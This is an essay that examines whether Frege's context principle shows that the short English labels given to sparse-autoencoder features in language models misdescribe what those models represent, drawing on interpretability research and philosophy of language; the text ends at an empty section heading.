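# Frege's context principle and the labelling of features in language models

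## Frege's principle and the practice of naming features

In 1884, the German logician Gottlob Frege laid down the context principle, which is to ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence, never in isolation. Interpretability researchers, who study how language models arrive at their outputs, seem to break this rule when they split a model's internal state into thousands or even millions of components, called features, and give each one a short English label. For example, feature 560 in the lowest layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, has the label "references to salt in various contexts". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) includes this label in a random sample of 25, along with "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "terms related to bonuses and rewards". Other features are normally active at the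 same time as feature 560, but its label mentions none of them.

Does Frege's principle, on any reasonable reading, show that feature labels misdescribe what a model represents? Two practical questions depend on the answer: whether the principle predicts the errors that tests have found in labels, and when a description built from labelled parts is still adequate.

No published work seems to apply Frege's context principle to the labels given to features in language models. Philosophers have long argued over what the principle requires of words, and engineers have spent the past few years testing labels against the behaviour of features. The closest work is Grindrod's, which discusses whether the discovery of features undermines a holistic view of meaning in language models but does not use Frege's principle.

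### What Frege wrote

Frege's *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*) is a short book about what numbers are. Its introduction lays down three principles, which are to keep the psychological apart from the logical, and the subjective from the objective; to follow the context principle; and never to lose sight of the difference between a concept and an object. Janssen's *Historical mistakes* quotes the context principle from page x as "nach der Bedeutung der Wörter muss im Satzzusammenhange, nicht in der Vereinzelung gefragt werden". In J. L. Austin's translation, the usual source for English readers, we should ask what a word means only "in the context of a proposition", and never by taking the word alone. Austin uses "proposition" to translate *Satz*, which is also the everyday German word for a sentence.

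Snapper (1974), in *Contextual Definition*, describes the three principles as safeguards against philosophical error in the study of the foundations of mathematics. In a passage quoted in *Philosophy and the Vision of Language*, Frege warns that someone who neglects the context principle will almost inevitably take mental images for the meanings of words, and so also break the rule that separates the psychological from the logical. The word "four" shows how this could happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a person might learn it from sentences such as "Jupiter has four moons" but hardly by coming across its meaning alone. Philosophers dispute how much the context principle claims beyond this advice.

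The context principle is distinct from three related ideas. Compositionality is the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole expression means. Many linguists and logicians call compositionality "Frege's principle", as Janssen points out, which has caused much confusion. Semantic holism is the view that an expression means what it does because of its relations to many or all other expressions of the language. Semantic atomism is the opposite view, that an expression can have its meaning whatever other expressions mean, and even if they did not exist.

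### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In the simplest description, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron.

A single neuron in a language model rarely stands for just one thing, and researchers met the same problem earlier in image classifiers. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, quotes Olah and colleagues' 2020 description of a neuron that responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Labelling them one at a time gives either a list of unrelated things or a label that covers only part of what the neuron does.

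The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it assigns each one a direction in activation space, and these directions are not all at right angles. Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent three subjects, salt, roofs and bonuses. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with salt at $(1, 0)$, roofs at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and bonuses at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron's activation then rises for salt and falls for roofs and bonuses, so that one neuron responds to three unrelated subjects.

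The directions work better. If a text is only about salt, the activation is $(1, 0)$. Its inner product with the salt direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is $-\tfrac12$, so setting negative values to zero gives the right answer. If salt and roofs turn up together, the activation is the sum $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the same test gives $\tfrac12$ for each, so both still register, but at half strength. This distortion, called interference, is why superposition is worthwhile only when few features are active at a time, a condition researchers call sparsity.

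Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the general picture as

$$f(x) = Az(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)a_M .$$

Here $x$ is a text and $f(x)$ is its activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. Each $a_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $A$ is the matrix with these directions as its columns. The number $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the text, and $M$ is the total number of features. Peng and colleagues take the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its activation should be a sum of a few directions, including one for tennis, one for each player, one for events in England and one for decisive victories. $M$ is much larger than $d$, but for any one text, $z_i(x)$ is nonzero for at most a small number $K$ of features.

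How much larger can $M$ be? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most $k$ features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log M$ is enough to store $M$ features and to read each of them off with a weighted sum, within a chosen margin of error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their analysis also shows exactly where interference comes in. To measure feature $i$, take the inner product of the activation with a reading vector $b_i$:

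$$\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle = z_i(x)\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j(x)\langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum after it is the interference from every other active feature. A good choice of vectors keeps this interference small but doesn't remove it, so the measured strength of one feature depends slightly on which others are active. This differs from the dependence on context in Frege's principle, because interference is a measurement error that a larger network with a neuron for each feature would not have. Frege's principle is about what a word means, and it applies even when everyone hears the word perfectly.

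### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows $A$ or $z(x)$ in advance. Researchers estimate both with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on a stock of recorded activations. Write $h$ for one activation. With vectors as columns, the two steps that Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set out are an encoding and a decoding:

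$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}c + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature, and multiplying it by $h$ gives each feature a raw score. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts these scores, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is $c$, a list of feature strengths that serves as an estimate of $z(x)$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each feature. These columns are the estimated directions, and together they form the autoencoder's dictionary. The sum of the columns, weighted by the strengths in $c$, plus a constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, is $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$.

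Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a single quantity small. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, it is

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\alpha$, a number that the researchers choose. A larger $\alpha$ increases the penalty on feature activity and so pushes the network towards using fewer features per token. Without this penalty, a wide enough autoencoder could copy its input without finding anything.

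Neither part of the score measures meaning. The autoencoder gets a low score by reconstructing its input accurately from few active features. Many of the resulting directions turn out to respond to texts with a recognisable subject, but the method does not guarantee this. Grindrod describes sparsity as an imperfect proxy for meaning, which seems right.

### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary comes without names. Feature 560 is a row in one matrix and a column in another until somebody looks at what activates it. With thousands of features in even a small dictionary, that somebody is usually another language model. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, and most later ones are variations on it:

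1. Run the model on a large body of text and record how strongly the feature is active on each token.
2. Collect passages in which it is active, usually those where it is strongest.
3. Show these passages to a language model and prompt it for a short description of what sets the feature off. This description is the label.
4. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it predict the feature's activity on them.
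5. Compare the predictions with the real activity. The correlation between the two is the label's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions follow the real activity perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the label doesn't help. Cunningham and colleagues report results for the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that label was slightly misleading. The highest score, 0.57, went to a label that combines the number 5 with a weaker response to personal names. Five features are too few to show how accurate labels are in general, but there is now much better evidence on that question.

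Grindrod notes that the labelling model is often given the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the next word, as well as the passages.

This procedure isolates each label from other features, but not from text. The labelling model is given whole passages, so it has the context in which the word "salt" appears. It is not given the rest of $c$: which other features were active on the same token, how strongly, and what they did in combination. A defender of labels can fairly reply to Frege that the passages already supply the context. Whether they do depends on whether the proper counterpart of Frege's sentence is a passage or the set of features active together.

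### The direction, its content and the label

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind distinguish these as the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is whatever inside the system carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. For feature 560, the vehicle is a direction in Gemma's activation space and the content, if the label is right, is salt. In Frege's case, the word is the vehicle and its meaning is the content.

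Researchers still use "feature" in different ways. Garg and colleagues reserve it for a function of the text, such as whether the text is a question, which would exist even if no model did. They call the direction a representation vector. People who train autoencoders more often mean the direction that the decoder writes. Liu and Deng prefer to count the encoder's weights as part of the feature too, because detecting something and acting on it are different operations. The label is separate from all of these, since it is an English phrase that somebody uses to assign a content to a vehicle. A good direction can therefore have a bad label.

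Good vehicles are not guaranteed to have contents either. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten even columns. Many of the strips would be identical, so one strip could help rebuild many words, which need not share any meaning. Similarly, an autoencoder's success at rebuilding activations from a stock of directions shows only that the directions are useful for that purpose. Evidence that they stand for something has to come from elsewhere, such as the texts that activate them and the effects of removing them.

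Labels can be criticised in two different ways, and one of Grindrod's examples illustrates both. The example is the token "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth. In a one-layer model with a dictionary of 4,096 features, four features contribute noticeably to that token. Human labellers had named them, roughly, for forms of "grow", for the ending "-ing", for words that predict "me" or "myself", and for physical verbs to do with the human body. The body-verb feature also has an automatic label, which describes physical actions and states that involve force or effort, though growing grim involves neither. When Grindrod looked up the texts that activate this feature most, he found phrases such as "her nostrils flared" and "eyes fluttered shut", in which the verb goes with a part of the body. The automatic label therefore looks at least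 partly false, because someone relying on it would not expect the feature to respond to fluttering eyelids.

The label for forms of "grow" is correct. Its only fault is that it is incomplete, since it doesn't show that three other features were active or what the four amount to together.

Cunningham and colleagues found a clearer example of an incomplete label in a feature that is active mainly on apostrophes. When they ablated it, removing its contribution during a run to see what changed, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as in "let's". The same dictionary has two more apostrophe features, one active in words like "we'll" and the other in words like "don't". The label "apostrophes" would be true of all three without distinguishing them. It would also leave out what the model uses each of them for. Liu and Deng raise this objection more generally, arguing that a label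 drawn from activating texts can be accurate without specifying what changes in the computation when the feature is switched off.

Frege's rule could support either charge, depending on how one reads it. If a word has no meaning at all outside a sentence, and features are like words in this respect, then every label for an isolated feature is false, even one with an excellent score, because the feature has no content of its own to describe. If the rule only forbids trying to find out what a word means by considering it in isolation, such a label can be true but incomplete.

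## What the context principle says about words

Frege laid down the context principle to help him say what numbers are. He thought most earlier writers had looked for them in the wrong place.

John Stuart Mill held that all knowledge comes from experience. He thought the number 3 consists in the existence of collections that look a certain way and that we can separate into two parts. Janssen's *Frege, contextuality and compositionality* quotes Frege's reply, "What a mercy that not everything in the world is nailed down", since on Mill's view 2 + 1 would then not be 3. Frege also asked what physical facts 0 could be based on, and whether anyone has to see a million things split into 999,999 and 1 before writing down the sum.

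Frege warned against assuming that numbers must be in the mind if they are not physical. If "four" meant a mental picture of four dots, arithmetic would be about pictures in people's heads. Each person would have their own four, and it would be hard to see why 2 + 2 = 4 should hold for everybody.

Frege thought that mental pictures were a poor guide even to physical things. Nobody can imagine the Earth at its real size, yet the word "Earth" has a meaning. In calculus, the symbol $dx$ for an infinitely small quantity calls up no useful picture either. He advised defining the sense of whole equations such as $df(x) = g(x)\,dx$ instead of looking for a line segment of length $dx$.

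### Defining number through a sentence

Frege treated number words in the same way. We have no picture of a number, so he set out to explain a sentence containing a number word, and he chose "the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs". Suppose the Fs are the cups on a table and the Gs are the saucers. If every cup stands on its own saucer and no saucer is empty, there are as many cups as saucers. Anyone can see this without counting or knowing any number words.

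Frege turned this into a definition. In modern notation, with $\#F$ for "the number of Fs", it is

$$\#F = \#G \iff \exists R\,\bigl[\forall x\,(Fx \to \exists! y\,(Gy \wedge Rxy)) \;\wedge\; \forall y\,(Gy \to \exists! x\,(Fx \wedge Rxy))\bigr].$$

The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if there is a relation $R$ (here, standing on) that pairs every F with exactly one G, and every G with exactly one F. "Exactly one saucer is under this cup" means that some saucer is under the cup, and that any saucer under the cup is that same saucer. So the condition after "if and only if" uses only logic, even though "exactly one" looks like a number word.

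Frege then defined the individual numbers. Zero is the number of things that are not identical with themselves, since there are none. One is the number of things identical with 0, since 0 is the only such thing. He defined an infinite number in the same way, as the number that belongs to a concept if the objects that fall under it pair off one-to-one with the finite numbers. Nobody can picture infinitely many objects, but Frege thought this didn't matter, because nobody can picture finite numbers either.

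The definition settles whether the number of cups is the number of saucers, but not whether the number of cups is Julius Caesar. To fix this, Frege gave number words definitions of their own by adding an explicit definition, on which the number of Fs is the collection of all concepts whose instances pair off one-to-one with the Fs. Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, argues that this was consistent with the context principle, which does not restrict the form a definition may take. If that is right, a short description of a single word is compatible with Frege's principle, and the objection to a short description of a single feature needs some other support.

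### Three readings of the principle

Stainton's *The Context Principle* starts from the idea that sentences come before words, and distinguishes three senses of "before".

On the **methodological** reading, the principle is advice to investigate a word's meaning by comparing sentences that contain it, rather than by considering the word alone and seeing what comes to mind. To find out what "one" means, we would ask what "One apple fell" and "One dog died" have in common, and what changes between "One dog died" and "No dog died".

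The argument for this advice is that it gets better results. It keeps mental pictures out, as Frege wanted, and it also turns up meanings that nobody would have guessed from the word alone. Ask people what "whether" means and they will have little to say. But they know that if Mary is not coming, "John knows whether Mary comes" implies that John knows she is not, and from judgements like this a linguist can work out what "whether" does. Janssen gives "every" as another example. Taken alone, it seems to mean $\forall x$, "for all $x$". Its behaviour in sentences like "every dog barks" suggests something more complicated,

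$$\lambda P\,\lambda Q\;\forall x\,[P(x) \to Q(x)],$$

which is a function that takes two concepts, such as being a dog and barking, and returns the claim that everything under the first also falls under the second.

Sometimes the advice leads to the conclusion that a phrase stands for nothing. "The king of France is bald" is puzzling if one begins by asking which object "the king of France" names, since there is no such king. Bertrand Russell began with the whole sentence, and took it to mean that there is exactly one king of France and that every king of France is bald. A rule for sentences of the form "the F is G" gives their meaning without assigning an object to "the F".

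On the **metasemantic** reading, the principle is about where meaning comes from. Stainton's example is the sound of the word "tofu", which means a curd made from soybean milk. The metasemantic question is what makes the sound mean that and not "sea lion". On this reading, only sentences have meaning in their own right, and words have it because of what they do in sentences.

The main argument for the principle comes from Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who did most to bring it back into discussion. He starts from Wittgenstein's view that expressions get their meaning from what people do with them, and adds that people can do something with a word only by uttering a sentence that contains it. Dummett calls a sentence "the smallest unit of language with which a linguistic act can be accomplished". With a sentence one can assert, ask or command, which he calls making a move in the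 language-game. It follows that sentences have meaning first, and that a word's meaning is only its contribution to them. The threat of a regress gives this conclusion some further support. If every expression got its meaning from a larger one, the chain would never end, so some expressions must have meaning that isn't derived from larger ones, and sentences are the obvious candidate.

One objection is that a language has infinitely many sentences, and nobody could learn them all before learning a word. Dummett replies that the principle concerns what meaning consists in, not the order in which people learn. Another reply is that a learner might pick up a few simple sentences from use, work out the words and grammar from those, and then recombine the words to understand new sentences. Richard Gaskin has defended a more recent version of the principle, in which only sentences and the possibility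 of communicating with them exist at the most basic level. On his view, words and their meanings are posits that theorists introduce to explain how people communicate.

The metasemantic reading may leave the meanings of words undetermined, which ought to worry anyone who writes labels. In the Spanish sentence "María no fuma" ("María doesn't smoke"), the natural analysis gives "no" the meaning "doesn't" and "fuma" the meaning "smokes". Another analysis lets "María no" stand for María and "fuma" mean "doesn't smoke", and the whole sentence still means the same thing. Other sentences with "fuma" seem to rule out this second analysis, but Quine and Putnam argued that one can rearrange the meanings of words throughout a language without changing the meaning of any sentence. If they are right, and if sentences are the only source of word meaning, then there is no fact about which analysis is correct,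 and a description of one word could fit every sentence and still have equally good rivals.

On the **psychological** reading, the principle is that a hearer understands a word only when it comes in a sentence. Dummett discusses a milder form. A person may know what "dog" means while not thinking about dogs, just as one knows a phone number while asleep, but on the milder form, using that knowledge always means grasping the sense of a whole sentence.

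An older line of thought about judgement supports this reading. Kant held that seeing that María is tall comes before seeing María. Wittgenstein compared naming a thing to putting a chess piece on its square, which is not yet a move. If understanding always means grasping something true or false, a single word seems to give a hearer nothing to grasp.

### Words used alone

People often speak in single words or phrases rather than full sentences. Stainton describes seeing a woman in a lovely garment and saying "Nice dress" to his wife, or holding up a letter and saying "From Spain". Small children seem to begin with single words. Everybody understands these utterances even though they aren't sentences, which may count against the context principle.

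This does no harm to the methodological reading. A rule that linguists must never consider a word in isolation is now too strict, but it is still good advice never to consider a word *only* in isolation, and following that advice still keeps us from taking mental pictures to be the meanings of words.

The metasemantic reading is harder to defend. "Nice dress" is a compliment and "From Spain" is a statement, so people can make moves with phrases, and Dummett's second premise looks false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that referring to something is a speech act that people perform with words. Sentences might still be the source of all meaning for some other reason, but defenders of the metasemantic reading now need a new argument. "María no fuma" is also less of a threat, because if the use of a word by itself helps to give it its meaning, that use could settle a choice between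 analyses that the sentences leave open.

The psychological reading faces a serious objection, because hearers understand words and phrases outside full sentences every day. Its defenders can reply that "Nice dress" is a shortened sentence, with "that is a" left unspoken. They must then treat a child's "doggie" as a one-word sentence meaning "there is a dog", and so as a different expression from the adult word. Stainton finds this implausible, and it does seem a lot to accept in order to keep the principle.

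A speaker who says "From Spain" while holding up a letter utters only a fragment of a sentence, but conveys a complete claim, that the letter is from Spain, which is true or false. So the arguments about judgement from Kant and Wittgenstein may well show that whole claims come first, but not that grammatical sentences do. Anyone looking for the counterpart of Frege's sentence outside ordinary language should distinguish the two.

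### Fixing a meaning and explaining it

Could compositionality rescue the metasemantic reading? It links the meanings of words to the meanings of sentences, and one can use the link in either direction. Stainton writes it as a sum, with the warning that meanings don't literally add up:

$$\text{whole} = \text{parts} + \text{structure}, \qquad \text{one part} = \text{whole} - (\text{other parts} + \text{structure}).$$

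Working out word meanings with the right-hand equation always satisfies the left-hand one, but this doesn't show which meanings come from which. We can calculate 12 from 7 and 5, or 5 from 12 and 7, and neither calculation shows that one of the numbers came first. Stainton's own comparison is with art. If most experts were always right about which works are beautiful, their judgement would be a reliable test of beauty, but it would not follow that their judgement *makes* anything beautiful.

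The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a revision of November 2025, distinguishes primacy from determination. Primacy means that one thing has its meaning *because of* another. Determination means only that the first cannot differ unless the second does too. Two things cannot each fully explain the other, but each can determine the other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Taken literally, Frege's remark that words have meaning only in a sentence implies that sentence meaning is more basic than word meaning. This conflicts with the view that sentences mean what they do because of what their words mean, but it is compatible with compositionality, which normally claims only that the meanings of the words and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the sentence.

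One can also read the context principle itself as a claim of determination, and the encyclopedia gives two versions:

- **All:** the meanings of all the complex expressions in which a word occurs, taken together, fix the meaning of the word.
- **Any:** the meaning of any one of those expressions is enough to fix it.

Take "conquered", which occurs in "Caesar conquered Gaul", "Cicero conquered Gaul", "Caesar conquered Rome" and so on. On the "all" version, "conquered" could not have meant something else unless at least one of these had also meant something else. This is compatible with compositionality for the same reason that the two temperature scales are compatible. The words and the structure fix each sentence, and the sentences between them fix each word. (Quine and Putnam's rearrangements are a reason to doubt even this, if the complex expressions in question are whole sentences.)

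The "any" version is a much bolder claim. It implies that the meaning of "Caesar conquered Gaul" alone settles what "conquered" means. This is incompatible with many standard theories of meaning. On one common theory, the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. "Caesar conquered Gaul or Caesar did not conquer Gaul" and "Elephants are grey or elephants are not grey" are both true in every possible world, so on this theory they have the same meaning. They also have the same structure. If that meaning fixed the meanings of their parts, "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Elephants are grey" would have to mean the same, which is absurd. The argument applies to every sentence, because every sentence is part of some such necessary truth.

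Frege's later theory of reference has the same problem, but more severely. On that theory a sentence refers to its truth value, so all true sentences refer to the same thing, and nobody could work out the reference of "conquered" from that. Other versions of the principle fall between "all" and "any", and say that some set of sentences smaller than the whole is enough to fix what a word means. These seem closer to how people learn words, since nobody hears every sentence and one is rarely enough.

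### What did Frege himself hold?

Janssen thinks that in 1884 Frege meant the context principle literally. Throughout the *Foundations*, Frege attacks authors who give meanings to words in isolation. When he explains number words, he assigns a sense to whole sentences and, in Janssen's view, none to the words inside them. On this account, Frege would have rejected compositionality outright in 1884. He later became less strict but never gave up the context principle. In one manuscript he compares the parts of a judgement to atoms, which never occur alone and leave one combination only to enter another. Janssen uses a footnote to show that Frege still stood by this comparison in 1893 or later.

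The best evidence on the other side is a 1914 letter to Philip Jourdain, in which Frege explains that we can understand sentences we have never heard because we build up their sense from parts that correspond to the words. This is close to a statement of compositionality. Janssen replies that Frege never sent this version of the letter, and that even there he mostly speaks of what a name contributes to a particular thought.

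Dummett tried to attribute both the context principle and compositionality to Frege. Pelletier (2001), in *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?*, quotes his solution, which distinguishes recognising a sense from explaining it. We recognise the sense of a new sentence by working it out from the words, so the words come first. The sentence comes first when we explain what it is for a word to have a sense at all, because we have to mention what the word does in sentences. The position is attractive whether or not Frege held it, since it accounts for how we understand new sentences and still allows a dictionary to give the meanings of individual words.

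Pelletier surveys several decades of this debate. Some scholars think Frege accepted only compositionality, and others think he accepted only the context principle. Still others think he changed his mind, or accepted both but about different things. Pelletier points out that one of these scholars, Hans Sluga, treats Frege's silence inconsistently. Sluga denies that Frege held a view that goes with compositionality because Frege never clearly acknowledged it, but argues that Frege kept the context principle because he never repudiated it. Pelletier concludes that neither principle deserves the name "Frege's principle". Frege may have believed in compositionality but never made it a central doctrine, and he did state the context principle but used it mainly to keep psychology out of arithmetic.

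The literal reading also looks false. As Cariani points out, any theory of names lets us ask what "Michelle Obama" means and get an answer. The reading also fits only part of the text. Frege states the principle four times in the *Foundations*. Two statements are about when words *have* a meaning, the one in his closing summary is about how to *explain* it, and the one in the introduction could go either way. Janssen can fairly cite the first two, but the explicit definition of number is awkward for him, and a rule about explanation better fits what Frege did.

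Cariani offers a modest alternative. If somebody with the authority to do so announces that "wowee" is to name the largest star in the universe, we need some assurance that there is exactly one such star before we can trust the name. We could in principle check by measuring stars, but numbers can't be measured, so the same demand seems impossible to meet for number words. Frege's answer, on Cariani's account, is that a definition of a number word is legitimate once we have given a meaning to every statement of identity in which the word occurs, which is why he took such care over "the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs". The principle is then one way of meeting a requirement, not a requirement itself. Cariani concludes that there is "no such thing as obeying the context principle", which would mean that nobody can break it either.

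### From the sentence to the whole language

The context principle is much weaker than semantic holism, though many philosophers have treated it as a first step towards holism. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), holism has the consequence that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. The priority of sentences does not imply this.

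Suppose that English speakers began to use "Gaul" for Spain. "Caesar conquered Gaul" would then mean something different, and so would every other sentence containing "Gaul". But "conquered" would keep its meaning, because it would contribute the same thing to the new sentence as it did to the old one, and sentences without "Gaul" would stay as they were. Even the "all" version of the principle permits this, since it requires only that some sentence change in meaning whenever a word does.

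Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* also describes molecularism, a middle position between looking at a single word and looking at a whole language. On this view, a meaning depends on a fairly small part of the language. For example, if "chase" means "try to catch", its meaning depends on "try" and "catch", but not on "bonus" or "roof".

Philosophers who argue from the primacy of sentences to holism add a further premise. Quine added a view about evidence, that experience never tests a sentence by itself, so that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Donald Davidson added a view about interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone working out when "Schnee ist weiss" (snow is white) is true, who has to make the answer fit with "Wolken sind weiss" (clouds are white) and "Schnee ist die Farbe der Wolken" (snow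 is the colour of clouds). Even refuting both atomism and molecularism would not be enough to establish holism. One would still have to show that every change in the facts that fix a word's meaning also changes the meaning, which is a substantial claim about meaning.

Frege took none of these steps in 1884. Pelletier argues that holism would not have helped with anything Frege was trying to do in the *Foundations*, and that later writers have read their own views into a few of his phrases.

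### What each reading would forbid in a dictionary

An ordinary dictionary gives each word an entry of its own, so it makes a fair test of how much each reading rules out.

| Reading | What it would forbid in a dictionary of words |
|---|---|
| Literal: a word has no meaning outside a sentence | Every entry that gives a word a meaning of its own |
| Methodological: look for word meaning in sentences | No entry, only writing one without looking at how the word behaves in sentences |
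| Metasemantic: word meaning comes from sentences | No entry, though several different dictionaries might be equally correct |
| Psychological: people understand words only in sentences | No entry, but a reader could not understand the word until it appeared in a sentence |
| "All": the complex expressions containing a word together fix its meaning | Two different meanings for a word in dictionaries that agree on all of those expressions |
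| "Any": each of those expressions fixes it alone | Two different meanings for a word in dictionaries that agree on even one of them |
| Licensing: sentences can show that a new name is in order | Nothing |

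## The case that features have meaning only in relation to one another

Semantic holism gets its best support from the way language models represent words. A model has a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector, instead of a definition. Usually no number in the list means anything by itself. The useful information is in how close one word's vector is to the vectors of other words.

A toy example in Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, shows how this can work. Take a stock of texts and count how often "dog", "cat" and "bird" turn up near three other words:

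| | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| near "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| near "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| near "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column of counts is the vector for the word at its head. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It comes to 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The counts put dogs closer to cats than to birds, though nobody put in any facts about animals.

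Word2vec, a small neural network from 2013, learns a vector for each word by predicting a missing word from the words around it. A typical vector has 300 numbers, and none of them corresponds to a word like "paws". But the distances between vectors follow a pattern. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". In a model that Grindrod and colleagues trained on twentieth-century novels, "coffee" minus "gray" plus "grey" was close to "tea".

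The numbers themselves can all change without affecting any of this. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$\langle Qu, Qv\rangle = u^{\top}Q^{\top}Qv = \langle u, v\rangle,$$

so rotating the whole space gives the vectors new coordinates and leaves every cosine as it was. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's meaning lies in its relations to nearby words, not in its coordinates, and they call this treating meaning *differentially*. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two models, that is a reason to think both represent it in the same way, even if one model uses 100 dimensions and the other 300. One could throw the space away and keep only a network, with words as its nodes and stronger links between words that are closer in meaning.

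The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had a similar idea long before word vectors existed. French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat. English has "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" has a different value from "mouton", even when both words refer to the same animal.

Unlike Word2vec, current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using information from the surrounding text. Grindrod and colleagues argue that this refines the holistic picture rather than replacing it, because the new vectors are still arranged by similarity of meaning.

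### Features as ingredients

Sparse autoencoders suggest another explanation. Suppose the vector for "king" is a sum of features for being masculine, royal, a leader and the head of a family. Then "king" would get its meaning from these features, and its vector would lie near the one for "queen" only because the two words share some of them. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and treats it as the main challenge to holism.

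The view also offers a simple account of how context changes a word's meaning. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", a model could start with its usual vector for "lion", remove the features for ferocious and large, and add ones for cuddly and soft. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed something similar for human language in 1963, building word meanings out of basic ones. Such an account need not be holistic, since "bachelor" would depend on the basic meaning *man* but "breakfast" presumably would not.

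A quick argument for the view is that an autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod tries to block this argument with the example of printed sheets of paper cut into columns, where a strip can be part of many printed words without being part of what any of them means. But many features have recognisable subjects and the strips don't, so he has to look at the features themselves.

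Grindrod begins with the four features that are active on "growing" in *Moby-Dick*. The feature for forms of "grow" was at 45% of its maximum strength, and the other three were between 8% and 15% of theirs. Together they describe the word's role fairly well. It is the "-ing" form of "grow", in a sentence about the narrator, with the narrator's mouth as the thing affected. But this is disappointing as an analysis of meaning, because nearly all the meaning of "growing" is in the feature for "grow", and nothing breaks that feature down into anything simpler. (Fodor, who later turned against such analyses, complained similarly that taking colour out of the meaning of "red" leaves nothing that could be a meaning.) Grindrod also picked this example because so few features were active. Usually more are active, and some have no obvious connection to the word's meaning.

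His random sample from Gemma-2-2b, five features from each of five layers, is even harder to reconcile with the idea of basic ingredients, because some of the labels name topics that are hard to see as ingredients of any word. Besides salt and roofs, the labels include the keyword "namespace" in computer code, sports injuries, video compression standards, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials.

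Grindrod blames this partly on researchers wanting a finer description of what the model is doing. Larger dictionaries give more detail, so dictionaries have grown, in one case to 34 million features, far more than the number of words in English. An autoencoder with that many features doesn't have to find a small set of basic ones, and it may learn one feature for blue squares instead of separate features for blue and for square.

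Some researchers have tried to correct this with Matryoshka autoencoders. These sort features into nested groups and train the smaller groups to rebuild activations on their own, which favours general features in those groups. Grindrod also sampled 25 features from one of these autoencoders. The most general group included a feature for the verb "to be", but also one for error handling in a particular kind of code compilation. The least general group included a feature for the word "the".

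Fifty labels is a small sample, and the labels themselves may be inaccurate. A language model wrote them, and Grindrod himself had found one such label, about physical force, to be partly wrong. If a basic feature had an overly specific label, the feature itself would seem too specific. Grindrod is suitably modest in concluding that it is "not currently plausible" that features are the ingredients of word meanings, without ruling it out.

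### One network of words and features

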